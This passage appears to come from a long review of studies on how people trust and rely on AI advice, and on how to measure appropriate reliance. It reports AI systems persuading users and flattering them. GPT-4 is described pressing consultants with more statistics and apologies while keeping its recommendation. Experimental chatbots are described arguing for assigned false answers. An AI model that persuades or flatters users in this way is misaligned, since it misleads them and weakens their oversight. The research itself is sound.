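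Inattention doesn't explain these results very well. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of participants, while the one-line message persuaded 17%. People were responding to the chatbot's arguments, but they couldn't reliably tell good arguments from bad ones.

The fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers among adults recruited online. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. In the first conversation, before any adviser had a record, people who disagreed with the chatbot adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI starts high and falls only when people see it make mistakes. But the chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', so people may have adopted its answers because it argued better.

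### When ratings are more informative than behaviour

After the conversations, participants rated their adviser on seven-point scales. In the first experiment, those whose chatbot had been wrong four times gave it 2.5 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, although 61% of them had just followed its advice.

In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, participants rated how often the chatbot had been wrong. The average rating was 3.0 for the chatbot that was always right and 4.0 for the other two, although people had followed all three about equally. In the third experiment, participants who received no feedback also rated the always-wrong chatbot as more deceptive than the always-right one. During the first four conversations, those using the always-wrong chatbot had resisted its false claims more often than others resisted true ones. They seem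 to have suspected individual answers without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

One reason to listen to what users say is that they may notice an assistant's errors but keep following its advice. A company that looks only at their behaviour will then think nothing is wrong, while their complaints may reveal the problem.

The ratings were far from perfect, though. Without feedback, participants didn't distinguish a chatbot that had been wrong half the time from one that had always been wrong. Even with feedback, they couldn't tell whether a bad adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. Jones and colleagues add that the ratings may have depended partly on whether participants had followed the advice.

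The participants also rated one adviser after five conversations with it, so their ratings are closer to distrust based on experience with that adviser ("you got my medicines wrong last year") than to general distrust of AI ("I don't trust AI").

Other features of the experiments make it hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. Most participants were students at one American university, answering short puzzles in a single session with no payment for accuracy. The chatbots had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, even a false one, whereas an ordinary assistant usually tries to be right. People might also learn more from months of use than from five conversations, if they find out how the advice turned out.

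### How well stated trust predicts reliance

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the system. The correlation between trust and how often they used the AI's verdict was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with above-average trust has about a 64% chance of above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

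The paper also reports a negative correlation within each of three groups of participants, grouped by the type of explanation they saw. At least one of the reported correlations must be wrong, because the groups were too similar in average trust and reliance for three negative correlations to combine into a positive one. The positive correlation seems more plausible, since participants' comments also linked distrust with checking. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

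That comment suggests another reason trust and reliance don't match closely. People who distrust a system may check its answer and then accept it. In the experiment, participants with less trust made more use of the evidence behind the verdicts. Most participants (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, where the evidence was on other websites, people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, but people also seem to check more when it takes less effort. Participants in the experiment, who had the evidence at hand, used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, even though nobody told them which were correct.

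People may also rely on a system they distrust because the alternatives are unpleasant or unavailable. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science, who said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more. They were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a teaching assistant, while AI was private and always available. One student called AI terrible at maths but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

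That student has made a considered choice, although it reveals little about their opinion of AI. Another student said they could check AI's answers without anyone judging them, so "I use it way more than I probably should". This is closer to a lapse, because the student disapproves of their own behaviour. Eight interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is.

### Offloading and surrender

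Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for deliberately giving part of a task to a tool, as when someone uses a calculator for long division. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast this with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

Researchers tested the idea on 1,372 people with puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

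People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles, although they didn't have to. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

This pattern alone doesn't prove surrender. Someone who knows that chatbots usually solve such puzzles could sensibly copy the answer, as they would with a calculator, and participants had no reason to expect hidden instructions. A later experiment is more persuasive because participants were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each puzzle. They did better overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced their accuracy. Shaw and Nave also found more surrender among people who trusted AI more, so attitudes had some influence.

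AI advice can also make people forget that they could wait or ask someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The study deliberately used an AI that was wrong almost every time, so a more reliable one might have a different effect. Someone choosing insurance without an assistant might realise that they can't compare the plans and phone a broker, but a fluent recommendation could make the call seem unnecessary.

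People can also choose to stop checking an AI's work. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes how a software team may knowingly give up some understanding of its own code to work faster. The loss then builds up unnoticed, partly because using AI makes people overestimate how much they understand. The decision to stop checking may have been sensible at first, but people might never reconsider it as the work becomes more important.

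Standard questionnaires may not reveal whether reliance is a considered choice or a lapse of attention. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students who had given up their judgement over what AI was doing. Multiple-choice questions didn't detect this loss of judgement, but the students described it and its emotional toll in written answers and focus groups. Some had found ways to take back control, such as editing the AI's plan before it wrote any code. An assistant may therefore learn more about whether a user has stopped thinking from an unprompted complaint than from a trust score.

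### Approving without reading

Coding agents provide the clearest modern parallel to the engine-gauge experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve each command before running it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests.

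If 97% of the commands are harmless, someone who reads every one should approve 97%, so that figure doesn't show that users are careless. Dangerous commands are a better test. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

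Complacency seems to explain the decline, but it is only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. Many probably read the command and didn't recognise the danger. According to the same report, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may be sensibly saving their attention for plans, where a mistake affects everything that follows. Anthropic uses the 97% figure to argue for a mode that asks for approval less often, so it has an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

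Whether a developer is wrong to approve commands without reading them depends on how common dangerous commands are and how many of them the developer would recognise. Suppose that reading a command takes 20 cents' worth of time and that a dangerous one would do $5,000 of damage. If the developer recognises 80% of dangerous commands, reading is worthwhile when more than one command in 20,000 is dangerous. If they recognise only 5%, it is worthwhile only when more than one in 1,250 is. A developer whose attention has already lapsed may therefore be making a sensible choice when they stop reading, because they would catch too few dangerous commands to justify the time.

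Making approval compulsory doesn't solve this, because an approval doesn't show whether the person read the work. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a system for reviewing scientific literature in which a researcher must approve the AI's work at several stages. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. They were only predicting their own behaviour, and might be more careful with a review that had their name on it.

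### What people do in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs of scrutiny in conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. They used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to answers that users could have checked. In 28.7% of them, the user disputed the answer or asked for support, for example with "What is your source?"

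The other 71.3% went on without a visible check, but they could have looked the answer up elsewhere, already known it was right or decided that it didn't matter. The 28.7% who did visibly check didn't necessarily check well, since asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same chatbot. Checking was often difficult. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but the surviving records of only 1.3% included a web address.

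Users' scrutiny varied greatly between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of answers. These made up 14.0% of conversations seeking technical help, but only 5.2% of those seeking help with writing. One possible reason is that people soon find out whether a technical fix works, but have no such clear test for a paragraph. This would fit the experiments on feedback, though Biswas and Lin didn't test it, and the technical answers may simply have been worse.

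People can also like an answer at the time and object to it later. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users asked for one romantic message after another, apparently sending them word for word, and others told Claude things like "you know better than me". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. But among rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions, which is a warning to companies that train models on ratings.

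Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, so a designer who wants to act on what users say must decide whether to believe what they say at the time or what they say later. The later statement has an advantage because by then the user knows how the advice turned out. However, Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer, though they had ratings for only some conversations.

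### Delegating and adopting in a quiz tournament

Most studies examine either whether people delegate a task or whether they accept an answer they have seen. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, examined both in 24 quiz matches between teams of experienced players and AI agents. They recorded 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to accept an answer.

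On some questions, any human or AI player could answer as soon as they were ready, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Between questions, teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game. If they didn't, they were delegating, because the AI could answer before anyone knew what it would say. On other questions, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AIs, along with the reasons and confidence scores for each suggestion, before making the final decision.

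Teams were good at deciding which AI suggestions to adopt. They missed 3.7% of opportunities to use a correct one and let AI mislead them in 1.5% of cases. With AI's help, their accuracy on these questions rose from about 43% to about 82%. But when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 60.7% of the time.

They were less skilful at delegating. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting AIs, but most muting came too late, after the AI had given wrong answers. A smaller number of decisions came too early, by about ten questions on average. The error rates for the two kinds of decision aren't directly comparable, but it makes sense that delegating would be harder, because a team has only the AI's past record to go on, whereas a team deciding whether to adopt an answer can judge the answer itself.

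These players were experts who cared about winning, could discuss the AI's suggestions and soon found out whether each answer was right. They also got better at choosing between conflicting AI suggestions as the tournament went on. Their reliance was plainly a considered choice most of the time. The insurance user has none of these advantages when delegating, and may have only one plan a year by which to judge the assistant.

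### When reliance counts as a choice

Someone's reliance on AI is good evidence of a considered choice if they had feedback on similar advice, time to think and a real alternative.

Feedback lets people adjust to how good the advice is, and Jones and colleagues' participants barely adjusted without it. Feedback isn't always enough, as Shaw and Nave found with their puzzles. People can sometimes manage without it if they have good evidence to check, as Warren and colleagues' participants did. But if a person has had neither feedback nor such evidence, their willingness to follow an assistant reveals almost nothing about the assistant's quality.

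Having time to review a command doesn't make approving it a considered choice unless the user also pays attention. A developer who approves a command between two other tasks may have had all afternoon to read it, but still not have read it carefully. The fiftieth approval in a row is weaker evidence of consent than the first, because the developer is probably paying less attention by then.

**A real alternative** is one the person knows about and could reasonably use. Without one, relying on the assistant may be rational, as it was for the student at 2 AM, but it doesn't show that the person is happy with the assistant.

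Few everyday decisions meet all three conditions. People choose surgeons without feedback, yet nobody thinks a hospital should ignore their choice. The conditions determine how much a designer can infer from reliance, but an unmet condition doesn't justify an assistant overruling anyone.

Someone who cooks an assistant's recipes every week easily meets the conditions for a considered choice, as long as they own cookbooks and aren't in a hurry. The assistant can keep suggesting recipes even if they say they don't trust AI.

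Suppose a user says they distrust an AI assistant but asks it to complete their health insurance enrolment form. If they write on the last night before the deadline, can't afford a broker and never learned how last year's rejected plans would have turned out, their request is still a good reason to complete the form. But it doesn't show that they have accepted the risk of losing their doctor, so the assistant should take their distrust seriously on that point. If they had written two weeks earlier, after comparing last year's recommendation with their medical bills and turning down a broker they could afford, the assistant could reasonably assume that they had already taken their distrust into account.

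## Whether an assistant that responds to distrust helps people decide better

An assistant could, for example, respond to distrust by giving more reasons for its advice, and give more warnings to a user who believes everything it says. This is worth doing only if it helps people make better decisions, which researchers have started to test.

### Matching explanations to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had laypeople answer school science questions and doctors diagnose patients from written symptoms. Each person made 30 decisions with a simulated AI, and each decision had three stages:

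1. The person chose an answer alone.
2. They saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then made a final choice.
3. They learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The AI was right 71% of the time. Some laypeople instead worked with a version that was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence. Working alone, laypeople got 67% of the questions right and doctors 74%.

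Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. When doctors distrusted the AI, they avoided more bad advice but also missed a lot of good advice.

In the main experiments, the AI gave some participants three or four sentences supporting its answer whenever their last trust rating was below 5. It gave others reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever their last rating was above 8. The table compares these participants with people at the same levels of trust who got no explanations. Its ranges cover the doctors and both groups of laypeople.

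| Trust rating | What the AI added | Targeted error | Both errors combined | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Reasons for its answer | Rejecting correct advice: down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Reasons against its answer | Accepting wrong advice: down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

Giving explanations on every question, regardless of the person's trust, worked less well. Always showing the doctors supporting reasons even made them less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and stop believing them.

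Laypeople with high trust did better if they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. For those with low trust, the AI displayed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before giving its answer, although it was doing no extra processing, and this made no difference.

The explanations also helped when laypeople used a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was very low or very high, people who got explanations had an accuracy of 68%, compared with 58% for people who got none.

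These results are promising, but the groups were small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. Srinivasan and Thomason mostly counted decisions instead of averaging over people, so someone who distrusted the AI throughout counted many times. When they averaged over people, most of the comparisons at low or high trust had fewer than ten people on each side. The explanations may also have changed later trust ratings, and therefore which decisions counted as low-trust. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which may account for some of the benefit.

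### What a trust rating says about one person

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between people's trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer. They grouped decisions by trust rating, calculated how often people switched at each rating, and correlated those averages with the ratings. Averaging hides most of the variation between people and between questions, so these correlations make trust look like a better guide to individual behaviour than it is.

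Suppose people switch 25% of the time when their trust is 0, and the rate rises by five percentage points with each step up the scale, to 75% at 10. The average switching rate at each rating then has a correlation of 1 with trust. But if each rating is equally common, the correlation between trust and single decisions is only 0.32. Someone using the rating to guess whether a person will switch would be right 64% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Warren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.425 across individual people, which is a more realistic guide for a designer than a correlation based on averages.

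Trust ratings can also fall for reasons unrelated to a system's quality. In an experiment reported in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), some participants corrected the boxes that an image-recognition system had drawn around objects. They trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than participants who only marked its answers right or wrong, although both groups used equally accurate systems. The effect disappeared in a task where the right correction was partly a matter of opinion. A user who has been correcting an assistant's mistakes may therefore distrust it more than its error rate justifies.

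### Asking about trust or guessing it

An assistant that could infer users' trust from past interactions wouldn't need to ask about it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to do this, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right and how much better it had done than the user. The best estimates correlated at about 0.5 with people's actual trust ratings.

None of the methods was good at spotting moments of very low or very high trust. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and missed cases, were 0.5 at most. A method would score 0.5 if half of the moments it flagged as low-trust really were and it missed half of the real ones. An assistant that relied on such a method would often defend its advice to people who already believed it.

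This is a good argument for listening to what users say about trust. Asking users to rate their trust also seems to do little harm. Laypeople who did so after every question got 62% of their final answers right, compared with 60% for those who never did.

The comparison may understate how well inference works, because a real assistant could also use the wording of a user's messages. But it would often lack the information these methods depended on, since it seldom learns whether its advice was right. A statement like "I don't trust AI" is also much less informative than a rating of one particular system after 20 answers.

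### Telling people to be sceptical

An assistant might do well to encourage distrust if distrust protects people from bad advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 131 people at Paderborn University. Participants sorted 216 images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice they thought came from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone was told that the AI was good but made some errors, and about half were also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered.

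Peters and Scharlau scored people on how well they told the two categories apart, where zero meant they couldn't tell them apart at all. Advice raised the average score by 0.85 in the group told to be sceptical and by 0.89 in the other group. The sceptical group gained less from correct advice. They may have lost slightly less from incorrect advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the four sub-experiments showed any benefit from the instruction. The instruction was meant to improve people's decisions, but it made them slightly worse overall.

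This is consistent with the results on matched explanations. Participants in Paderborn heard the warning once, before they started, whether or not they were inclined to trust the AI. It gave them no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants were warned when their trust was high and given a specific reason why the current answer might be wrong.

Repeating a general warning may help in some tasks. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people advice from a language model on law-school reasoning questions and on the number of beans in a jar. Under every piece of advice, some people saw a reminder to verify the information. On the reasoning questions, those who saw the reminder followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% for those who didn't, and resisted bad advice 56% of the time, versus 44%. The reminder didn't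 clearly improve reliance on the bean estimates, and it didn't measurably improve accuracy on either task.

### Friction, explanations and sources

Much of the research on slowing users down builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. They asked people to replace one ingredient in each pictured meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion with an explanation. Others were slowed down, for example by having to wait before the suggestion appeared.

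When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people who had only an explanation went along with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced friction. But only 27% of people with friction found the right ingredient on those questions, compared with 49% of people who had no AI. Across all questions, friction and explanations produced almost the same accuracy. Friction also helped more when people enjoyed difficult thinking, at least when the researchers measured the whole decision, including the choice of replacement.

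Later results depend heavily on the setting. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three kinds of friction did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that friction can make over-reliance worse and that doctors tire of repeated alerts.

The question in a prompt may matter more than how much the prompt slows people down. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Questions about what would happen if a step changed worked less well, although participants thought they were more helpful. Asking both kinds wasn't better than asking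 about assumptions alone.

Explanations have a mixed record too. In the experiments that *AI Watchdog* reviews, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources. Its 308 participants answered factual questions with two possible answers. The questions were chosen because most people get them wrong, and the AI was right half the time. The last column gives people's estimated accuracy if they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 85% of the time.

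| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Estimated accuracy with an 85% assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 60% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 69% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 67% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 71% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But sources alone aren't always best, because rejecting correct answers also lowers accuracy. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources improves accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. Someone who always accepted the answers of an assistant that is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than people in any row of the table, but would also accept all of its mistakes.

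These sources were real and mostly accurate. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they had sources but opened none. Those who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with.

An assistant can also say how unsure it is. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording. Bo and colleagues tried highlighting the words the model was least certain of. On the reasoning questions, people resisted bad advice more often (62% of the time, compared with 44%), but they also seemed to follow good advice less often. The highlights mark words the model nearly replaced with others, which aren't necessarily in claims that are likely to be false.

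### When the distrusted party argues its own case

Giving a distrustful user more arguments for the advice raises an ethical problem, because the arguments come from the party the user distrusts. A longer sales pitch won't reassure a customer who doubts a car dealer's honesty. More arguments therefore mainly help users who doubt the assistant's competence rather than its honesty.

For their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason asked GPT-4o to write a "convincing" case for every possible answer, including answers it would not have given itself. They then showed participants the case for whichever answer the simulated AI gave, so distrustful participants sometimes read a persuasive defence of a wrong diagnosis. This was a reasonable way to imitate an AI that is sincerely mistaken, but a company shouldn't give a real assistant the same instruction.

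The version with Llama was more honest. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the advice. Distrustful users saw the reasoning from one of the attempts that produced that answer. Trusting users saw the reasoning from an attempt that reached a different answer, if there was one, so the model could give reasons against its advice only when its own attempts had differed.

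An ordinary assistant may start arguing for its own recommendation without being told to. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more supporting statistics. When they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong to defend its choice, but the flattery still gave the consultants no reason to accept that choice.

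Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes a more favourable view. In an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election, the models' most common strategies were being polite and using evidence. But the researchers had told the models to argue respectfully, and a polite adviser can still mislead people by giving only the facts that support one side.

Informing and persuading can both use true statements to change a user's mind, but in practice only informing helps the user tell good advice from bad. Persuasion makes people accept more of both, while information increases their acceptance of good advice more than their acceptance of bad advice.

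Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affected people's acceptance of an AI's answers to science and maths problems that most participants couldn't solve. Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. Explanations that argued both sides raised acceptance of correct answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%. Palod and colleagues say that no other kind of explanation improved both figures, but in their results, summaries of the AI's reasoning did so slightly. With only 25 people per group, differences of this size could be due to chance. Participants found the one-sided explanations helpful more often than the two-sided ones (83% compared with 72%), so a company that relied on users' ratings might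 choose the more persuasive kind.

By this test, Srinivasan and Thomason's supporting reasons did inform people, because the two error rates combined can fall only if people accept more correct advice without accepting as much extra wrong advice. But distrustful people saw only the reasons for the advice, and trusting people saw only the reasons against it. An assistant could instead give everyone both sets of reasons and use their stated trust only to decide which to put first. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't test that.

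A company also has more to gain from persuading distrustful users, which gets them to use the product more, than from warning trusting users, which may get them to use it less. It could adopt only the persuasion half of the scheme and cite the experiments in its defence. Srinivasan and Thomason note, however, that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-reliance because it could be liable for the resulting mistakes.

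### Telling users that the assistant tracks their trust

Srinivasan and Thomason encourage designers to tell users when an assistant models their trust, and warn against using the model to manipulate people. They didn't test what happens when users know. Their participants knew they were rating their trust, but not necessarily that the AI would change its arguments in response.

Users should know when an assistant adjusts its argument because they hesitate. An assistant that does this without telling them is behaving like a salesperson. A good reason for choosing a health plan should remain good after the user learns why the assistant mentioned it. The "AI is thinking..." message fails this test because it could work only on people who believed it.

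Some users might misreport their trust to get the treatment they prefer. This is mostly harmless, since someone who exaggerates their distrust to see more evidence just gets the evidence they wanted. Privacy is a bigger concern. A stored trust score is personal data, and some people distrust AI because of what companies do with their data. The assistant can respond to the remark in the current conversation without storing a score. It can also tell the user what it is doing in one sentence, such as "You said you don't trust AI, so I've started with the main reason this plan could be wrong for you."

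### Distrustful users who have already delegated

Supporting reasons helped Srinivasan and Thomason's distrustful participants because they were rejecting too much good advice. The insurance user says they distrust AI, which suggests that they might reject a good plan, but they have also asked the assistant to choose for them, which suggests that they might accept a bad one. An assistant that responded only to the stated distrust would argue for its plan to someone who was already about to accept it.

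This user has a greater need for a reason against the plan, preferably one they can check. The assistant might say that the insurer last updated its list of doctors four months ago, and link to the list. If the user then turned down a suitable plan only because an AI had picked it, the assistant would be more justified in explaining the plan's advantages.

There is little direct evidence for giving reasons against the advice to users who report low trust but accept it anyway. Some of Srinivasan and Thomason's participants did this, but the published results don't show whether such reasons would have helped them.

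## How to measure appropriate reliance

Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by asking people to answer a question alone, showing them the AI's answer, and letting them change their own. If their first answer matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. The most useful measures therefore cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree.

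### Measures for disagreements

Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that whenever a user and an assistant disagree, one of them is right. The user can switch to the assistant's answer or keep their own. Researchers use five measures to describe what the user does:

- The switch rate is the share of all disagreements in which the user switches.
- Under-reliance is how often the user keeps their own answer when the assistant is right.
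- Over-reliance is how often the user switches when the assistant is wrong.
- Relative AI reliance is how often the user switches when the assistant is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps their own answer when the assistant is wrong.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. When a task has two options, these equal 100% minus under-reliance and 100% minus over-reliance, respectively. When a task has more options, the user and the assistant can both be wrong in different ways, but they leave those cases out.

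Suppose two users each disagree with the assistant 100 times, and the assistant is right in 60 of those cases. User A never says they distrust AI, but user B often does.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the assistant is right (60 cases) | 45 | 30 |
| Switches when the assistant is wrong (40 cases) | 20 | 10 |
| Switch rate | 65% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 50% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 25% |
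| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 75% |
| Correct final decisions | 65 | 60 |

Over-reliance and under-reliance rates add up to 75% for both users, but A makes five more correct decisions. B's under-reliance rate is 25 points higher, which leads to 15 more errors across the 60 cases where the advice is correct. B's over-reliance rate is 25 points lower, but this prevents only 10 errors because the advice is wrong in only 40 cases.

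The sums are equal because both users follow correct advice 25 percentage points more often than incorrect advice, which means they are about equally good at telling one from the other. But the sum doesn't measure whether they switch as often as they should, which depends on how often the assistant is right when they disagree with it. A does better than B if the assistant is right in more than half of those cases, and worse if it is right in fewer than half.

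An assistant is usually less accurate when it and the user disagree than it is overall, because disagreements exclude the easy questions on which both agree. In the earlier insurance example, the assistant found the right plan 85% of the time and the user 70%. With two plans and unrelated mistakes, the assistant would be right in about 71% of their disagreements.

The sum also leaves out the cost of each mistake. Suppose rejecting good advice means overpaying by $400, while accepting bad advice means $2,000 in doctor's bills. A's mistakes then cost $46,000 in total and B's cost $32,000, so B is better off for being distrustful. B's total is lower whenever accepting bad advice costs more than one and a half times as much as rejecting good advice.

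Other ways of combining the two errors can be worse. Bo and colleagues, who tested reminders to verify advice on law-school questions, also report the ratio of how often people follow correct advice to how often they follow wrong advice. A scores 1.5 and B scores 2, although B gets fewer decisions right. Someone who switched only once, to a correct answer, would have an infinite ratio but get only 41 of 100 decisions right.

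Even measures with the same name can be calculated differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) divide both errors by the total number of disagreements. A's over-reliance is then 20% instead of 50%. By this method the two errors sum to 35% for A and 40% for B, which is the share of each one's decisions that were wrong. Anyone comparing over-reliance across papers has to check what the researchers divided by.

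### Why one ratio isn't enough

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI misjudged half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Switched to wrong advice |
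|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 30% | 72% | 28% |
| Verdict and highlights | 39% | 69% | 31% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. I think the last column suggests otherwise. People who saw only the verdict followed wrong advice 28% of the time and correct advice 30% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. They kept most of their correct answers because they seldom switched at all. The highlights widened the gap from about 1.5 to 8 percentage points, which is still small but more interesting than either ratio alone.

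A more recent experiment has the opposite problem, because its combined score rose with no evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people with explanations overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A combined score can rise just because people follow the AI more, as long as the AI is usually right.

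Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if a person with AI is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Their participants didn't meet this demanding standard. User A does, because A gets 65 disagreements right and someone who always followed the assistant would get 60. User B doesn't, because B also gets 60. But people who are behaving sensibly can fail this standard. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and its errors follow no pattern that a user could spot, always following it may be the best anyone can do, yet a user who did so would fail because they would only match the assistant's accuracy.

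### Separating two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always takes the better bet. If the assistant has a 95% chance of being right and the user has a 60% chance, the ideal decision-maker follows the assistant every time, including the 5% of the time when it is wrong. The usual measures would count those cases as over-reliance, even though following the assistant was the better bet.

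The method needs four scores:

1. *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
2. *M* is the best score that anyone could get while switching as often as the actual user does.
3. *S* is the user's actual score.
4. *N* is the score from always following whichever of the two, user or assistant, is better on average.

Guo and colleagues call *R* − *M* the reliance loss, which is what the user loses by switching too often or too rarely. They call *M* − *S* the discrimination loss, which is what the user loses by switching in the wrong cases. They divide both by *R* − *N*, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice.

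For simplicity, suppose the ideal decision-maker knows every answer, so that *R* is 100. User A switches 65 times. At best, A switches in all 60 cases where the assistant is right and in five where it is wrong, for a score of 95. User B switches only 40 times, so B can score at most 80.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
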